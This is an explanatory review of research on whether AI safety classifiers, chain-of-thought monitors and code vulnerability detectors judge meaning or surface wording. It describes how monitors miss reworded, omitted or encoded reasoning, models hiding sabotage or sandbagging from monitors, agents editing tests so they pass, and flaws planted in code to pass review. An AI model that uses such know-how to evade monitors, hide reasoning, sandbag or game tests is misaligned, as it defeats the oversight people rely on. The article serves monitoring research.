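A classifier can also respond to the source of a text, as it does to style. Karne at first took the harmless training prompts from a different collection than the one used to set thresholds. Every trained guard then needed a threshold above 0.99, and the one trained on original wordings did worse than the guard without this training. In another version, all the harmless training prompts contained harm words. False positives on XSTest fell to 0.3%, but the guard gave some ordinary prompts scores near 1. Raising the threshold to compensate reduced its recall to 40%.

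### Why hard negatives backfired

A common remedy for false alarms is to add hard negatives, which are safe examples that resemble unsafe ones. Karne added 1,350 of them from OR-Bench, a benchmark of safe prompts that models tend to refuse. For the guard trained with both kinds of rewrite, the hard negatives lowered false positives on XSTest by only one point and cut recall on unseen benchmarks from 55% to 44%, the same recall it had before any training.

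OR-Bench prompts are mostly indirect requests about sensitive subjects, all labelled safe. The guard learned to treat that style as safe, so it let through harmful prompts in the unseen benchmarks, many of which are written the same way. Recall on Karne's own test requests stayed at 91%, presumably because the training data also contained harmful requests rewritten in that indirect style. Without those rewrites to counter the association between indirect wording and the safe label, recall fell from 42% to 4%.

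Matched negatives worked better. Karne took 450 harmless requests that contained harm words and rewrote each at all three levels of directness. This reduced false positives on XSTest from 9.4% to 6.8%, and a distillation term reduced them further to 4.8%. Distillation here means penalising the guard for moving away from its original verdicts on harmless examples. For such an example, the loss becomes

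−log s(safe) + Σ s(k) log(s(k)/t(k)),

where s(k) is the probability that the trained guard gives to verdict k and t(k) is the probability that the original guard gave it. The second term is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. Varying its weight from 0.3 to 10 made little difference.

The drawback was lower recall on harmful requests that use persuasion, which fell from 36% to 23% but stayed well above the original guard's 8%. Recall on another group of adversarial benchmarks rose from 69% to 74%. False positives on harm words remained far above the original 0.4%.

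The same recipe worked on Llama Guard 3, with larger side effects. Training on harmful rewrites alone raised recall from 5% to 99%, but the guard then flagged 38% of indirect harmless requests. Adding harmless rewrites lowered that rate to 1.3% and recall to 91%, but false positives on harm words reached 30%. Matched negatives and distillation cut those false positives to 13%.

It is less clear that these guards judge meaning. The test requests were new, but the same procedure produced the wording of both the training and test requests, so a guard could do well by learning to ignore one rewriter's idea of directness. The gain on unseen benchmarks, from 44% to 55%, shows that some of the improvement transfers. Those benchmarks include translations and ciphers, so the lower scores there partly reflect harder material. A developer also has to think of a style before balancing it across the labels.

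### Letting the guard read the policy

A classifier trained on examples isn't given the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common, which could be a style. The guard model gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as input, so a developer can change the policy without retraining the model.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested both models with several policies at once, counting an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy. The larger model scored 46%, against 33% for the general model it was based on and 43% for GPT-5-thinking. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still do better.

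These tests didn't vary the wording, but Karne's tests did. Of the four text guards Karne tested, gpt-oss-safeguard had the steadiest flag rate, but it still flagged fewer requests as the wording softened. Reasoning about a policy seems to reduce a classifier's dependence on form without removing it.

Reasoning can also make a safety classifier worse at low false positive rates. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model as a safety classifier and compared its verdicts with and without written reasoning. Across the models they tested, reasoning tended to improve overall accuracy. But with the false positive rate held to 1%, it cut the fine-tuned classifier's recall from 40.0% to 13.8%, because it made the model overconfident in wrong verdicts. In one case, the model's estimate that a safe prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. When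 wrong verdicts score as high as right ones, no threshold can separate them. Averaging the scores from the two modes recovered most of the benefits of each.

Reasoning also takes a lot of compute, as much as 16% of OpenAI's total in some launches. OpenAI reduces this by having small classifiers choose which content to examine, but the reasoning model then never examines what those classifiers miss. Newer guards shorten the reasoning by doing it in the network's internal states rather than in words. *RealGuard* (2026) reports decisions in 27 to 57 milliseconds, at least 12 times faster than GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, and with slightly better scores. Llama Guard 3 took 29 milliseconds. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) compresses the reasoning about a policy into ten such internal steps and runs about 11 times faster than a comparable model that reasons in text. Its guard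 names the clause that a text violates, so a person can still check the basis of a verdict.

The policy's wording can also affect verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, moving the policy's exceptions to the front changed some of them. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, so the judges were clearly using the policy's content. Across all the rewrites that kept the policy's meaning, three of the four small models changed 3.5 to 7.6 percentage points more verdicts than they did when rerun on the same input. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no such excess. This suggests that more capable models depend less on a policy's wording, although one model is weak evidence.

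Guards that check an AI agent's actions may also see the user's request. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* translated only the request and left the proposed action unchanged. Across nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translating the request into French changed 1.5 percentage points more verdicts than the placebo did, and translating it into Amharic changed 4.4 points more. One request in Turkish raised the share of steps that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed no verdicts in any language, but it also gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the request. It may not have been using the request, so its stability doesn't show that it understood the request in every language.

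### Reading the whole exchange

Some answers have no clear meaning without the question. "Yes, that's the day" reveals a product's launch date only if the customer has just asked whether the launch is on 12 March. A guard that reads only answers can't catch this leak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier, built at Anthropic, that avoids this problem. It reads the prompt and then re-evaluates the conversation as the answer appears. The paper compares it with an older design that used separate classifiers for prompts and answers. People paid to find weaknesses tried to get forbidden information about weapons, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

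| System | Compute, relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Activation probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

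The exchange classifier had less than half the older design's rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate rests on only two cases. If the two systems were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in almost a million queries, which is stronger evidence. But context may not explain all of the improvement, because the exchange classifier also used a larger model to check answers than the older design did, and the later systems faced partly different questions and rewards.

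Most of the compute savings come from checking in two stages. In the final system, a probe monitors every conversation using almost no extra compute and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's 0.55 and the classifier's 0.45. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. If the older design in the table added about the same amount of compute, the final system adds less than 1%.

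Combining a probe with a text classifier worked better for Cunningham and colleagues than it did in Karne's experiments. On past attack attempts, their probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. One likely reason the combination worked better is that their monitors received both the request and the answer, while Karne's received only the request.

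The two-stage design still depends on the probe, because the exchange classifier checks only the conversations that the probe passes on. Reading the answer should make the probe less dependent on how the user phrased the request. The published tests don't measure that separately, because they counted successful attacks and did not compare verdicts on different wordings of the same request.

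## Do chain-of-thought monitors depend on the words a model uses?

A chain-of-thought monitor reads what an AI system writes for its own use before it answers or acts, whereas a guard model reads what passes between the system and a user. The crudest chain-of-thought monitor is a keyword search. Suppose a coding agent has to make a set of tests pass, and it edits the tests instead of fixing the program. Searching its reasoning for "cheat", "hack" and "bypass" will catch "I'll bypass the tests" but not "I'll adjust the expected values so everything comes out green".

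A word-frequency classifier is a little better because nobody has to think of the words in advance. It learns from labelled traces (the reasoning from individual attempts at a task) how strongly each word points towards or away from misbehaviour. But in its basic form it ignores word order, so "I should fix the code, not the tests" gets the same score as "I should fix the tests, not the code".

A language model can tell those two sentences apart. The developer gives it the task, the whole trace and a question such as "Did the agent tamper with the tests?", and it returns a verdict or a score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares a monitor that is given only the reasoning, one that is given only actions and outputs, and one that is given everything. OpenAI uses the third kind to monitor Astra in practice, and the most urgent alerts page its security team.

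### Reworded, absent or encoded

Even a good reader can miss a relevant thought, and the remedy depends on why.

A trace may contain the thought a monitor is looking for but express it in different words. OpenAI saw this in a set of coding tasks designed so that no honest program could pass. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing the constraint. Astra, the newer model, often described its workaround as ordinary modularisation (splitting code into separate parts). OpenAI attributes Astra's lower score on short traces in these tasks mostly to the monitor's threshold for calling a trace suspicious, and partly to this mildly euphemistic wording. It doesn't take the wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

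The model may also never have written the thought down. A monitor that relies on the trace then can't detect it, and rewriting the trace won't recover it. Not every omission matters, though. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that leaves "2 × 2 = 4" out of a long multiplication. A monitor that already knows this fact can still follow the calculation.

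Finally, the reasoning may be encoded so that the model can use it but the monitor can't understand it. For example, the model might hide its reasoning in sentences about something else. Paraphrasing the trace might destroy the hidden reasoning, but it wouldn't reveal it to the monitor.

Only rewording is a problem of surface form, which a monitor better at reading ordinary language could solve, and it explains little of what has gone wrong with the newest models. OpenAI investigated why Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's and found that most of the gap came from shorter traces that omitted or weakened the evidence, including more empty or nearly empty traces. It found no sign of encoded reasoning. In one set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave readable reasons that looked independent of the change and left out the evidence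 the monitor needed.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

The test suite that OpenAI published in December 2025 contains 13 evaluations in 24 environments. OpenAI groups them into three types:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, for instance by adding a hint to a question, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- Process tests use problems with few routes to a solution, such as a physics question that requires certain theorems. The monitor has to identify the route the model took.
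- Outcome-property tests ask the monitor to predict something that a grader can check in the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

The score is called g-mean², and it multiplies recall by the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false positive rate)

A monitor with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate scores 0.72. Flagging everything or flagging nothing scores 0, and flagging by coin toss scores 0.25.

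Intervention tests have to estimate how often a hint changed the answer, because nobody can tell whether it caused one particular answer. Suppose a model picks B in 20% of runs without the hint and 80% with it. Some of the hinted runs would have ended in B anyway, but the hint must account for at least (80 − 20)/80, or 75%, of the B answers. The monitor therefore gets a full recall score if it reports the hint's influence in at least 75% of the hinted runs that ended in B.

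This calculation is unreliable when the hint has almost no effect, because random variation then looks like an effect. Guan and colleagues now divide the runs for each question into two parts. They use the first part to decide whether the effect is large enough to count, and the second to calculate the score. The correction changed one worrying result from a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Monitorability had seemed to drop late in a training run because the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and the monitor was penalized for not detecting sandbagging that hadn't occurred.

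### What the tests found

OpenAI found that, in almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with access to the reasoning than with actions and outputs alone. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. At equal capability, a small model reasoning at length was easier to monitor than a large one reasoning briefly, so a developer could make monitoring easier by running a smaller model for longer, which would take more computation and slightly reduce capability. But on a test called Scruples, in which the user hints at a preferred answer to a moral question, monitors seldom detected that the model had gone along with the user.

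Follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" recovered some of what the models had left out. Most of the benefit came from the new reasoning the questions prompted. Giving the monitor only the answers helped less.

OpenAI also checked how monitorability changes during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that has a model try tasks and strengthens whatever earned a high reward. Over two large training runs, monitorability rose early and did not fall much afterwards. Later results were less reassuring. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that a monitor reading only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths, though the gap narrowed for long traces. The monitor with access to everything also did worse. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower on almost every test, largely because it wrote much less.

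The monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. In some tests this reflected a real gain, because Astra more often acknowledged in its final answers what had influenced them. In another test, the monitor did better only because Astra hid leaked figures less skilfully.

All these scores warrant some caution. Hint tests must discard every question on which the hint makes no clear difference. The remaining questions differ between models, so a difference in scores may reflect the questions rather than the models. Following a hint also isn't the same as misbehaving, so a model that openly mentions a professor's suggestion may be less open about sabotage.

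Tests that do involve misbehaviour need a reliable label for it. The impossible coding tasks count any program that passes as a cheat, because the limits on its length or running time are meant to be unreachable. But the limits are set by scaling down a reference solution's figures, and some of those solutions are longer than necessary. In 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Flash met a 96-character limit with a 93-character program, without cheating. A monitor that correctly judged this run innocent would be marked wrong. OpenAI found a similar problem when it reviewed another of its tests by hand. Most of the apparent misses were disagreements between the monitor and the grader, or involved approvals that the monitor could not see.

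The tests also don't reword a trace and rerun the monitor, so they don't measure how often rewording changes the monitor's label. Their results combine the effects of rewording, absence and encoding, and someone has to read the traces to tell which is responsible.

### Can a model control how it reasons?

If a model could shape its reasoning at will, it could in principle hide whatever a monitor looks for. OpenAI's CoT-Control evaluation tests this indirectly with more than 13,000 tasks, each of which combines a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords. Of the 13 reasoning models OpenAI tested, the best followed the instruction in 15.4% of traces and the worst in 0.1%. Models often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Control improved with model size but declined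 with longer reasoning. One small open model's score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning.

Astra is far better at this. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7%, Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. Longer traces are harder to control, so these figures should be compared only with figures for traces of similar length. The 0.3% that The Decoder, a technology news site, reported for GPT-5.4 Thinking was for traces of 10,000 characters, probably about twice as long. The Astra and Sol figures cover the same range of lengths, so the difference between them reflects a real change. Astra's control also increased during reinforcement learning, reversing the earlier trend. OpenAI doesn't know why, but is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning.

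In one example, the models were told to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly. Sol and GPT-5.5 both included the answer in their reasoning despite the instruction.

Most of the instructions concern surface form. Writing a trace in lowercase letters doesn't change its meaning, and any language model can still read it. Avoiding a keyword defeats a keyword search, but a monitor that understands the rest of the sentence may not need the keyword. To conceal its reasoning, a model must leave out or falsify the content that matters and still do the task, which is a different skill from changing surface form.

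Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found evidence that the instructions in these tests require different skills. They tested twelve models on eight instructions. Six asked the model to add something to its reasoning or change its style, for example by numbering the sentences or writing in Spanish. The other two asked it to suppress a given word or the first person. Models that were good at one of the six tended to be good at the rest, with an average rank correlation of 0.61 (where 1 means the same ranking and −1 the reverse). The correlation between the two suppression tasks was 0.74. Between the two groups the average correlation was −0.29, so a single controllability score combines abilities that models don't tend to have together.

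In a physics test, models that were better at adding and styling were easier to monitor (correlations from 0.29 to 0.74), while models that were better at avoiding a word were harder to monitor (−0.55). Other tests showed weaker or mixed patterns, and Van Deventer and colleagues treat the correlations as descriptive because twelve models are too few to support stronger conclusions.

Low scores can also understate a model's abilities. Qwen3-32B begins its reasoning with "Okay" more than 99% of the time, even when told to write in capitals, so it usually breaks that rule with its first word. A model trying to mislead a monitor could keep its usual opening and change something later.

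In more direct tests, OpenAI instructed Astra to hide sabotage. Astra evaded monitors that read only the reasoning much more often than Sol did, but a sensitive monitor with access to everything missed almost nothing. These tests measured ability under instruction, so they don't show how often a model would try this unprompted. In OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol.

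### Must hard reasoning appear in the text?

In 2025, Emmons and colleagues used experiments on Google's Gemini models to argue that there is a limit to how much reasoning a model can hide, whatever its goals. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If a task takes more consecutive steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The most damaging tasks are hard, so by this argument a model attempting one has to write out its working where a monitor can see it.

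In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), Dhoot repeated the experiments on 11 models from six families. Each model answered 60 multiple-choice science questions that it could usually get right without help. Some versions of a question included a simple hint that gave away a wrong answer, and others included a hint that took some calculation. For example, one hint said the answer was the letter (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and points to C.

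Every model chose a wrong answer more often when a simple hint pointed to it, even counting only the responses that didn't mention the hint. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With the harder hints, the increase was at most 5 points, and models that followed such a hint wrote out the calculation.

That supports the argument, though Dhoot points out that the experiment can't show why models ignored the harder hints. The models may have been unable to decode them, or less inclined to follow a hint secretly when they had to reason. A second experiment compared each model's accuracy at decoding hints with and without a reasoning trace, to measure how much the model needed the trace. This depended on the model as much as on the task. Most models needed to write out the multiplication of large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Nearly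 all could solve short logic puzzles without writing out their reasoning, but gpt-oss-120b and OLMo3-32B could not. So a developer who shows that a task forces one model to reason in writing can't assume that it will force the next model to do so.

Models mostly wrote down their reasoning even on tasks they could do silently. The rate of concealment stayed below 30% for every combination of model and task, with little relation to whether the model needed to write its reasoning down. If necessity were the only reason models did so, they should have hidden much more on the tasks they could do silently. The habit of writing out reasoning helps monitoring now, but it is easier to train away than a limit on computation.

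According to Transformer, an AI policy publication, the UK's AI Security Institute found that without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve maths problems that take a human expert about half an hour, roughly ten times Sol's limit. OpenAI has no plans to offer Astra with its reasoning switched off, but Astra sometimes writes an almost empty trace anyway, so the range of tasks it could complete without leaving evidence has grown.

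Even where the argument holds, it shows only that the text must contain the working, not that a monitor can read it. None of Dhoot's experiments tested encoded reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra seems unable to hide reasoning that a task requires, which is encouraging, but failing to find a code is weaker evidence than finding one. The text also doesn't have to include a motive. An agent that plants a flaw in a program may have to work out where to put it, but it doesn't have to write that the flaw is deliberate.

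*The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compares the reasoning that models write in a separate thinking phase with reasoning that they write in the visible answer. In its sandbagging experiments, where models knew that a monitor was watching, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, underperformed undetected in 8% of attempts when it reasoned in its thinking phase and in 47% when it reasoned in the answer. It went undetected more often in the answer because it left out explicit statements of intent. This suggests that the task alone doesn't determine what a model has to write. An outside evaluator who sees only visible reasoning also can't assume that hidden reasoning would look the same. The styles differ so much that, for some models, one or two features, such as how much the text sounds like someone talking to themselves, are enough to identify which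 kind of reasoning a text is more than 90% of the time.

### When counting words beats reading

Reading for meaning may not always be the best approach for a monitor. In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine tasks that involve predicting something about a model from its reasoning or conversation. They compared GPT-5.2 as a reader with activation probes and with a word-frequency classifier, which gives more weight to words that are common in one trace but rare in others. On six of the nine tasks, the best probe or word-frequency classifier beat the best version of the reader.

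The gap was widest on a task about Qwen3-32B, which often rechecks the same answer repeatedly. Given part of a trace, the monitor had to predict whether the model would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. To get reliable labels, the researchers ran the model 50 times from the same point and kept only cases where at least 45 runs agreed. They also balanced trace lengths so that a classifier couldn't do well from length alone. Probes and word counts did far better than GPT-5.2, which scored worse than chance. Every version of the reader, when tuned on unfamiliar material, predicted a stop at least 93% of the time, while the correct rate was 50%.

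A trace contains no statement that it is about to end, so a monitor has to predict the stop from statistical patterns in the wording. A classifier trained on thousands of examples can learn which phrasings tend to come before a stop, whereas GPT-5.2 had only a description of the task and at most a handful of examples. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that a newer model or a better prompt might do better.

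The result also doesn't hold for every task. In one task, the prompt mentioned that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, which was always correct, and the monitor had to decide whether the model had deferred to the professor or reached the answer by itself. The table gives g-mean² on questions like those used to train the classifiers and on questions about everyday physical situations, which the classifiers had not seen.

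| Monitor | Familiar kinds of question | Unfamiliar kind |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, given no examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Attention probe | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The reader beat the word-frequency classifier in both columns, but the probe, which combines activations from the whole trace, did best on unfamiliar questions. The ranking changed again on a related task about deferring to a user's opinion. The reader and the best probe both scored above 0.8 on familiar material but fell to about chance on unfamiliar material, while the word-frequency classifier's score fell the least.

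Word counts need so little computation that they can run on every trace. They may also fail on different cases from a language-model monitor, the condition under which Yang's text-matching rules were useful. But they depend entirely on how the monitored model usually phrases its reasoning. A new version of the model could change its phrasing without changing its behaviour, and none of these tests reworded a trace to see whether the classifier's verdict changed. Converting traces to a standard wording before the check would not help, because it would remove the phrasing that the classifier uses as evidence.

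## Can code reviewers recognise a flaw after the program is rewritten?

An AI agent can plant a flaw in a program without mentioning it in its reasoning, but the flaw has to be in the code, where a reviewer can look for it. Sabotage in code is a flaw that the author, human or AI, added on purpose and wrote to pass review, whereas most flaws are accidents. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, whether or not it was deliberate, and nearly all the research on automated reviewers is about finding vulnerabilities.

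### When are two programs the same?

Suppose the company with the secret launch date has a web page that must stay hidden until the launch. A programmer might write:

```python
if today < launch_date:
    show("Coming soon")
else:
    show(product_page)
```

Another might negate the condition and swap the two branches:

```python
if not (today < launch_date):
    show(product_page)
else:
    show("Coming soon")
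```

The two programs show the same page on every date, so they are equivalent. *Assessing Code Understanding in LLMs* (Laneve, Spanò and colleagues, 2025) also treats programs as equivalent when they give identical outputs for identical inputs.

This test is more conclusive than any available for ordinary text. People can argue about whether "Prevent any unauthorized access" means the same as "Don't let anyone in", but a single input that produces different outputs proves that two programs differ. If the second programmer had negated the condition but forgotten to swap the branches, running the program on any day in February would have revealed the mistake. Confirming that two programs are equivalent is harder, because nobody can try every input and no method works for all programs.

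Small differences are also easy to miss. The conditions "not (x < 5)" and "x >= 5" look interchangeable, but they differ when x is "not a number", a special value that many languages produce when a calculation fails. Any < or >= comparison with that value is false, so the first condition is true and the second is false.

As with text, whether two programs are equivalent depends on the policy. Two password checks might accept the same passwords, though one takes longer the more characters of a guess are right. They are equivalent under a rule about who gets in, but not under a rule against leaking information about the password.

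### Detectors that lose track of a flaw

A vulnerability detector is a classifier that reads code, usually one function, and labels it vulnerable or safe. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on C and C++ functions from real projects. They took the labels from security patches. If a patch had repaired a function, the version before the patch counted as vulnerable. The test set had 23,144 functions, of which 694 were vulnerable.

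They then rewrote the test functions with four rules, including the branch swap. Each rewrite applied one rule in one place, so a function with five suitable branches produced five new versions. This gave 48,182 rewrites. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of safe functions that the detector does not flag.

Negating conditions and swapping branches reduced the detectors' performance by 15.8% on average, compared with only 1.3% for splitting a compound condition into separate branches. Li and colleagues suggest that swapping branches moves blocks of code, which can put unrelated lines between where a value is set and where it is used.

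One detector, UniXcoder, lost just 0.1% on average across the four rules. Its original training included a contrastive task, which teaches a model to represent different versions of the same code similarly. This resembles the consistency training that Pinneri and Louizos used on guard models. The contrastive task is a plausible explanation for UniXcoder's stability, but Li and colleagues didn't train a version without it to check.

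The rewritten test set also had a different mix of functions from the original. Functions with many branches appeared many times, and functions with none didn't appear in the branch-swap test. If branching functions are harder to judge, some of the 15.8% would have occurred without any rewriting. UniXcoder's steady performance suggests this effect was small.

UniXcoder was steady but not very accurate. It caught 78% of the vulnerable functions in the original test set, but only 8% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable, because safe functions were much more common. In newer code from a separate collection, it caught 59% of the vulnerable functions.

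Other changes to the code had smaller effects. When Li and colleagues replaced the names of variables and parameters with labels like VAR0, balanced accuracy fell by only about 1%, because the detectors missed more flaws but also raised fewer false alarms. The names had apparently been contributing to both correct and false alarms. Removing line breaks, which seldom affect what a C program does, lowered one detector's score by 6.9%.

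The smaller detectors were also excessively invariant because they read at most 512 tokens of a function. In 1,473 of 5,480 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, the part within that limit was identical in both versions, so these detectors had to give both the same verdict, however good they were at detecting flaws.

### Did the rewrites keep the meaning?

All of this assumes that the rewrites are equivalent to the originals. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) checked this in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*. They found 28 publications that used supposedly meaning-preserving transformations of code. Four had available software that was suitable for C, and these supplied 39 transformations. They applied each transformation to functions from Devign, a widely used set of vulnerable and safe C functions, and read up to 20 of the results for each. They found that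 23 of the 39 changed what at least one function did.

In one case, a transformation moved the declaration of a loop counter inside the first loop that used it. This broke the program because a second loop used the same counter, which no longer existed there. Another tool renamed variables without accounting for functions that contain assembly code, the low-level instructions that C programmers sometimes embed.

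This weakens earlier claims of fragility, because a detector may be right to change its verdict on a program that now does something else. It also makes the accuracy figures less reliable, since researchers normally copy the original's label onto the rewrite, and that label may be wrong if the rewrite removed the flaw or broke the program. Li and colleagues describe no check of their 48,182 rewrites. None of the transformations that Hort and colleagues took from NatGen, one of their four sources, passed the check, and NatGen's transformations include a branch swap. This shows that a simple rule can go wrong in practice, though not that Li and colleagues' version was faulty.

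The figure of 23 out of 39 counts transformations, not rewritten functions, and one bad result was enough to fail a transformation that might work nearly everywhere else. Some failures arose because Hort and colleagues applied the tools to code that the toolmakers hadn't planned for. The original experiments used other data, so they may have contained few errors or none.

The detectors were still fragile after the check. When Hort and colleagues ran two small detectors on functions rewritten with the 16 remaining transformations, 49% of the verdicts changed, about half from vulnerable to safe and half the other way. Undetected errors in the rewrites can't explain most of these changes, because a transformation with no errors in 20 functions would have a true error rate of at most 14%.

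The 49% is about what we would expect if the detectors had labelled the rewritten functions by tossing a coin. When Hort and colleagues took a majority vote over the versions of each function, hoping to improve accuracy, it fell from 65% to 51% for one detector and from 62% to 48% for the other. Always answering "safe" would have scored about 54%. The result may be this extreme because the rewriting tools altered formatting that the detectors had learned to expect, as with the missing line breaks in the study by Li and colleagues, though that would still mean the detectors depended on form.

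### Can a language model follow the program?

A large language model can reason about what code does before giving a verdict, which should make it less dependent on layout. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska tested this in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) by asking nine models what a Python program would output for a given input. They then made five kinds of equivalent edit, with at most one edit per version, and ran each edited program against its tests to confirm that it still worked correctly. The tests can't cover every input, but they were run on every rewrite, whereas Hort and colleagues read only a sample of theirs.

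The table shows scores for three of the models on LiveCodeBench, a set of 479 programs from coding contests. Each score is the percentage of programs whose output the model predicted correctly.

| Edit | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 100.0 | 62.6 |
| Rename variables | 98.5 | 68.1 | 76.6 |
| Mirror comparisons ("a < b" becomes "b > a") | 81.0 | 76.0 | 58.5 |
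| Swap if/else branches | 78.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| Turn "for" loops into "while" loops | 72.4 | 55.3 | 49.1 |
| Write out the last pass or two of a loop separately | 29.0 | 29.6 | 18.4 |

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the best models depend heavily on syntax, but the largest drops may have arisen simply because some edits fitted few programs. A program without a loop can't have its loop rewritten, and the paper doesn't give the number of programs that each edit fitted. If the percentages are shares of all 479 programs, every program that an edit didn't fit counts as a failure. Two different models ended up suspiciously close together, both just below 30%, in the last row. They were also close on a second set of 800 programs, at 23% and 24%. Perhaps only about 30% of the contest programs had a suitable loop, and both models got nearly all of those right.

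Renaming is a better test because almost every program has a variable to rename. GPT-5.2 was unaffected, but Gemini 3 lost 32 percentage points, so at least one strong model seems to have been sensitive to names. Qwen2.5-Coder's improvement is probably an artefact, because each program could have two edited versions, which gave a model more chances to be right about at least one.

The paper also reports changes in predictions that unsuitable programs can't explain. SemCoder, a small model trained to reason about code, was wrong about the original version of 36.5% of the contest programs but right about an equivalent version. For GPT-5.2, the figure was 2.7%. Here too, extra chances to be right account for some of the changes, and GPT-5.2 had few mistakes to correct.

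The researchers also had experts read the models' explanations for the unedited programs. Half of the correct answers from Mistral, a small model, were based on faulty reasoning, compared with 0.2% of GPT-5.2's. So GPT-5.2 usually traced the program's steps, though it may have seen some of these public programs in training.

Predicting a program's output is easier than reviewing its code in one important way, because the researchers supply the input. A reviewer has to work out which input would expose a flaw, and that input may be rare.

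Comparing two versions of a program is closer to what a reviewer does when a colleague submits a change. Laneve and colleagues asked seven chatbots from early 2025 whether pairs of Python programs were equivalent. The edited versions contained needless copies of variables or calculations that always gave the same result, which compilers routinely remove. The chatbots wrongly called equivalent programs different in 41% of cases, or 29% when the prompt mentioned what kinds of edit to expect. Adding pairs that differed brought the overall error rate down to 24%, so the chatbots were better at spotting a real change than at recognising a harmless one. The study used only 11 small programs and models that are long out of date. But it still shows that a reviewer can fail by rejecting harmless rewrites, which wastes time and gives people a reason to ignore its warnings.

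### Accuracy on clean code is a poor guide

*SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of security in AI coding tools, includes new experiments on whether the most accurate detectors are also the most robust. This matters if developers choose a reviewer by benchmark score alone. The experiments compared six general language models with a version of UniXcoder trained to find vulnerabilities, first on unmodified C and C++ functions and then after six kinds of edit intended to mislead a detector.

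Accuracy on the unmodified code had little correlation with robustness to the edits. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 each lost about 19% of their accuracy on average, UniXcoder about 6%, and GPT-4o about 4%. On the unmodified functions, the six language models had F1 scores between 0.61 and 0.66 (F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are right). UniXcoder scored about 0.85, but it was trained on functions from the same collection as the test.

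Seven models are too few to establish that the two properties are unrelated. An average can also make a detector look steadier than it is. For example, over four of the edits, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 6.3% on C but rose by 6.7% on C++. A rise after an equivalent edit also suggests that form affects the verdict. Still, the result shows that developers have to measure robustness separately.

### Giving the reviewer a graph

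Instead of training a model to see through differences in syntax, a developer can give it a representation in which many of them matter less. A code property graph combines three descriptions of a program:

- The syntax tree records how the code is built. In the launch-page program, the "if" statement has a condition and two blocks beneath it.
- The control-flow graph records what can run after what. An arrow labelled "true" leads from the condition to one block, and an arrow labelled "false" leads to the other.
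- The dependence graph records what affects what. One arrow runs from the line that sets the launch date to the condition that uses it, and others run from the condition to the statements it controls.

Swapping the branches adds a "not" to the syntax tree, reverses the order of the blocks and switches the "true" and "false" labels. The dependences stay the same, because the launch date still feeds into the condition and the condition still controls both statements. Searching the graph for a path that reaches the product page without a date check would find none in either version.

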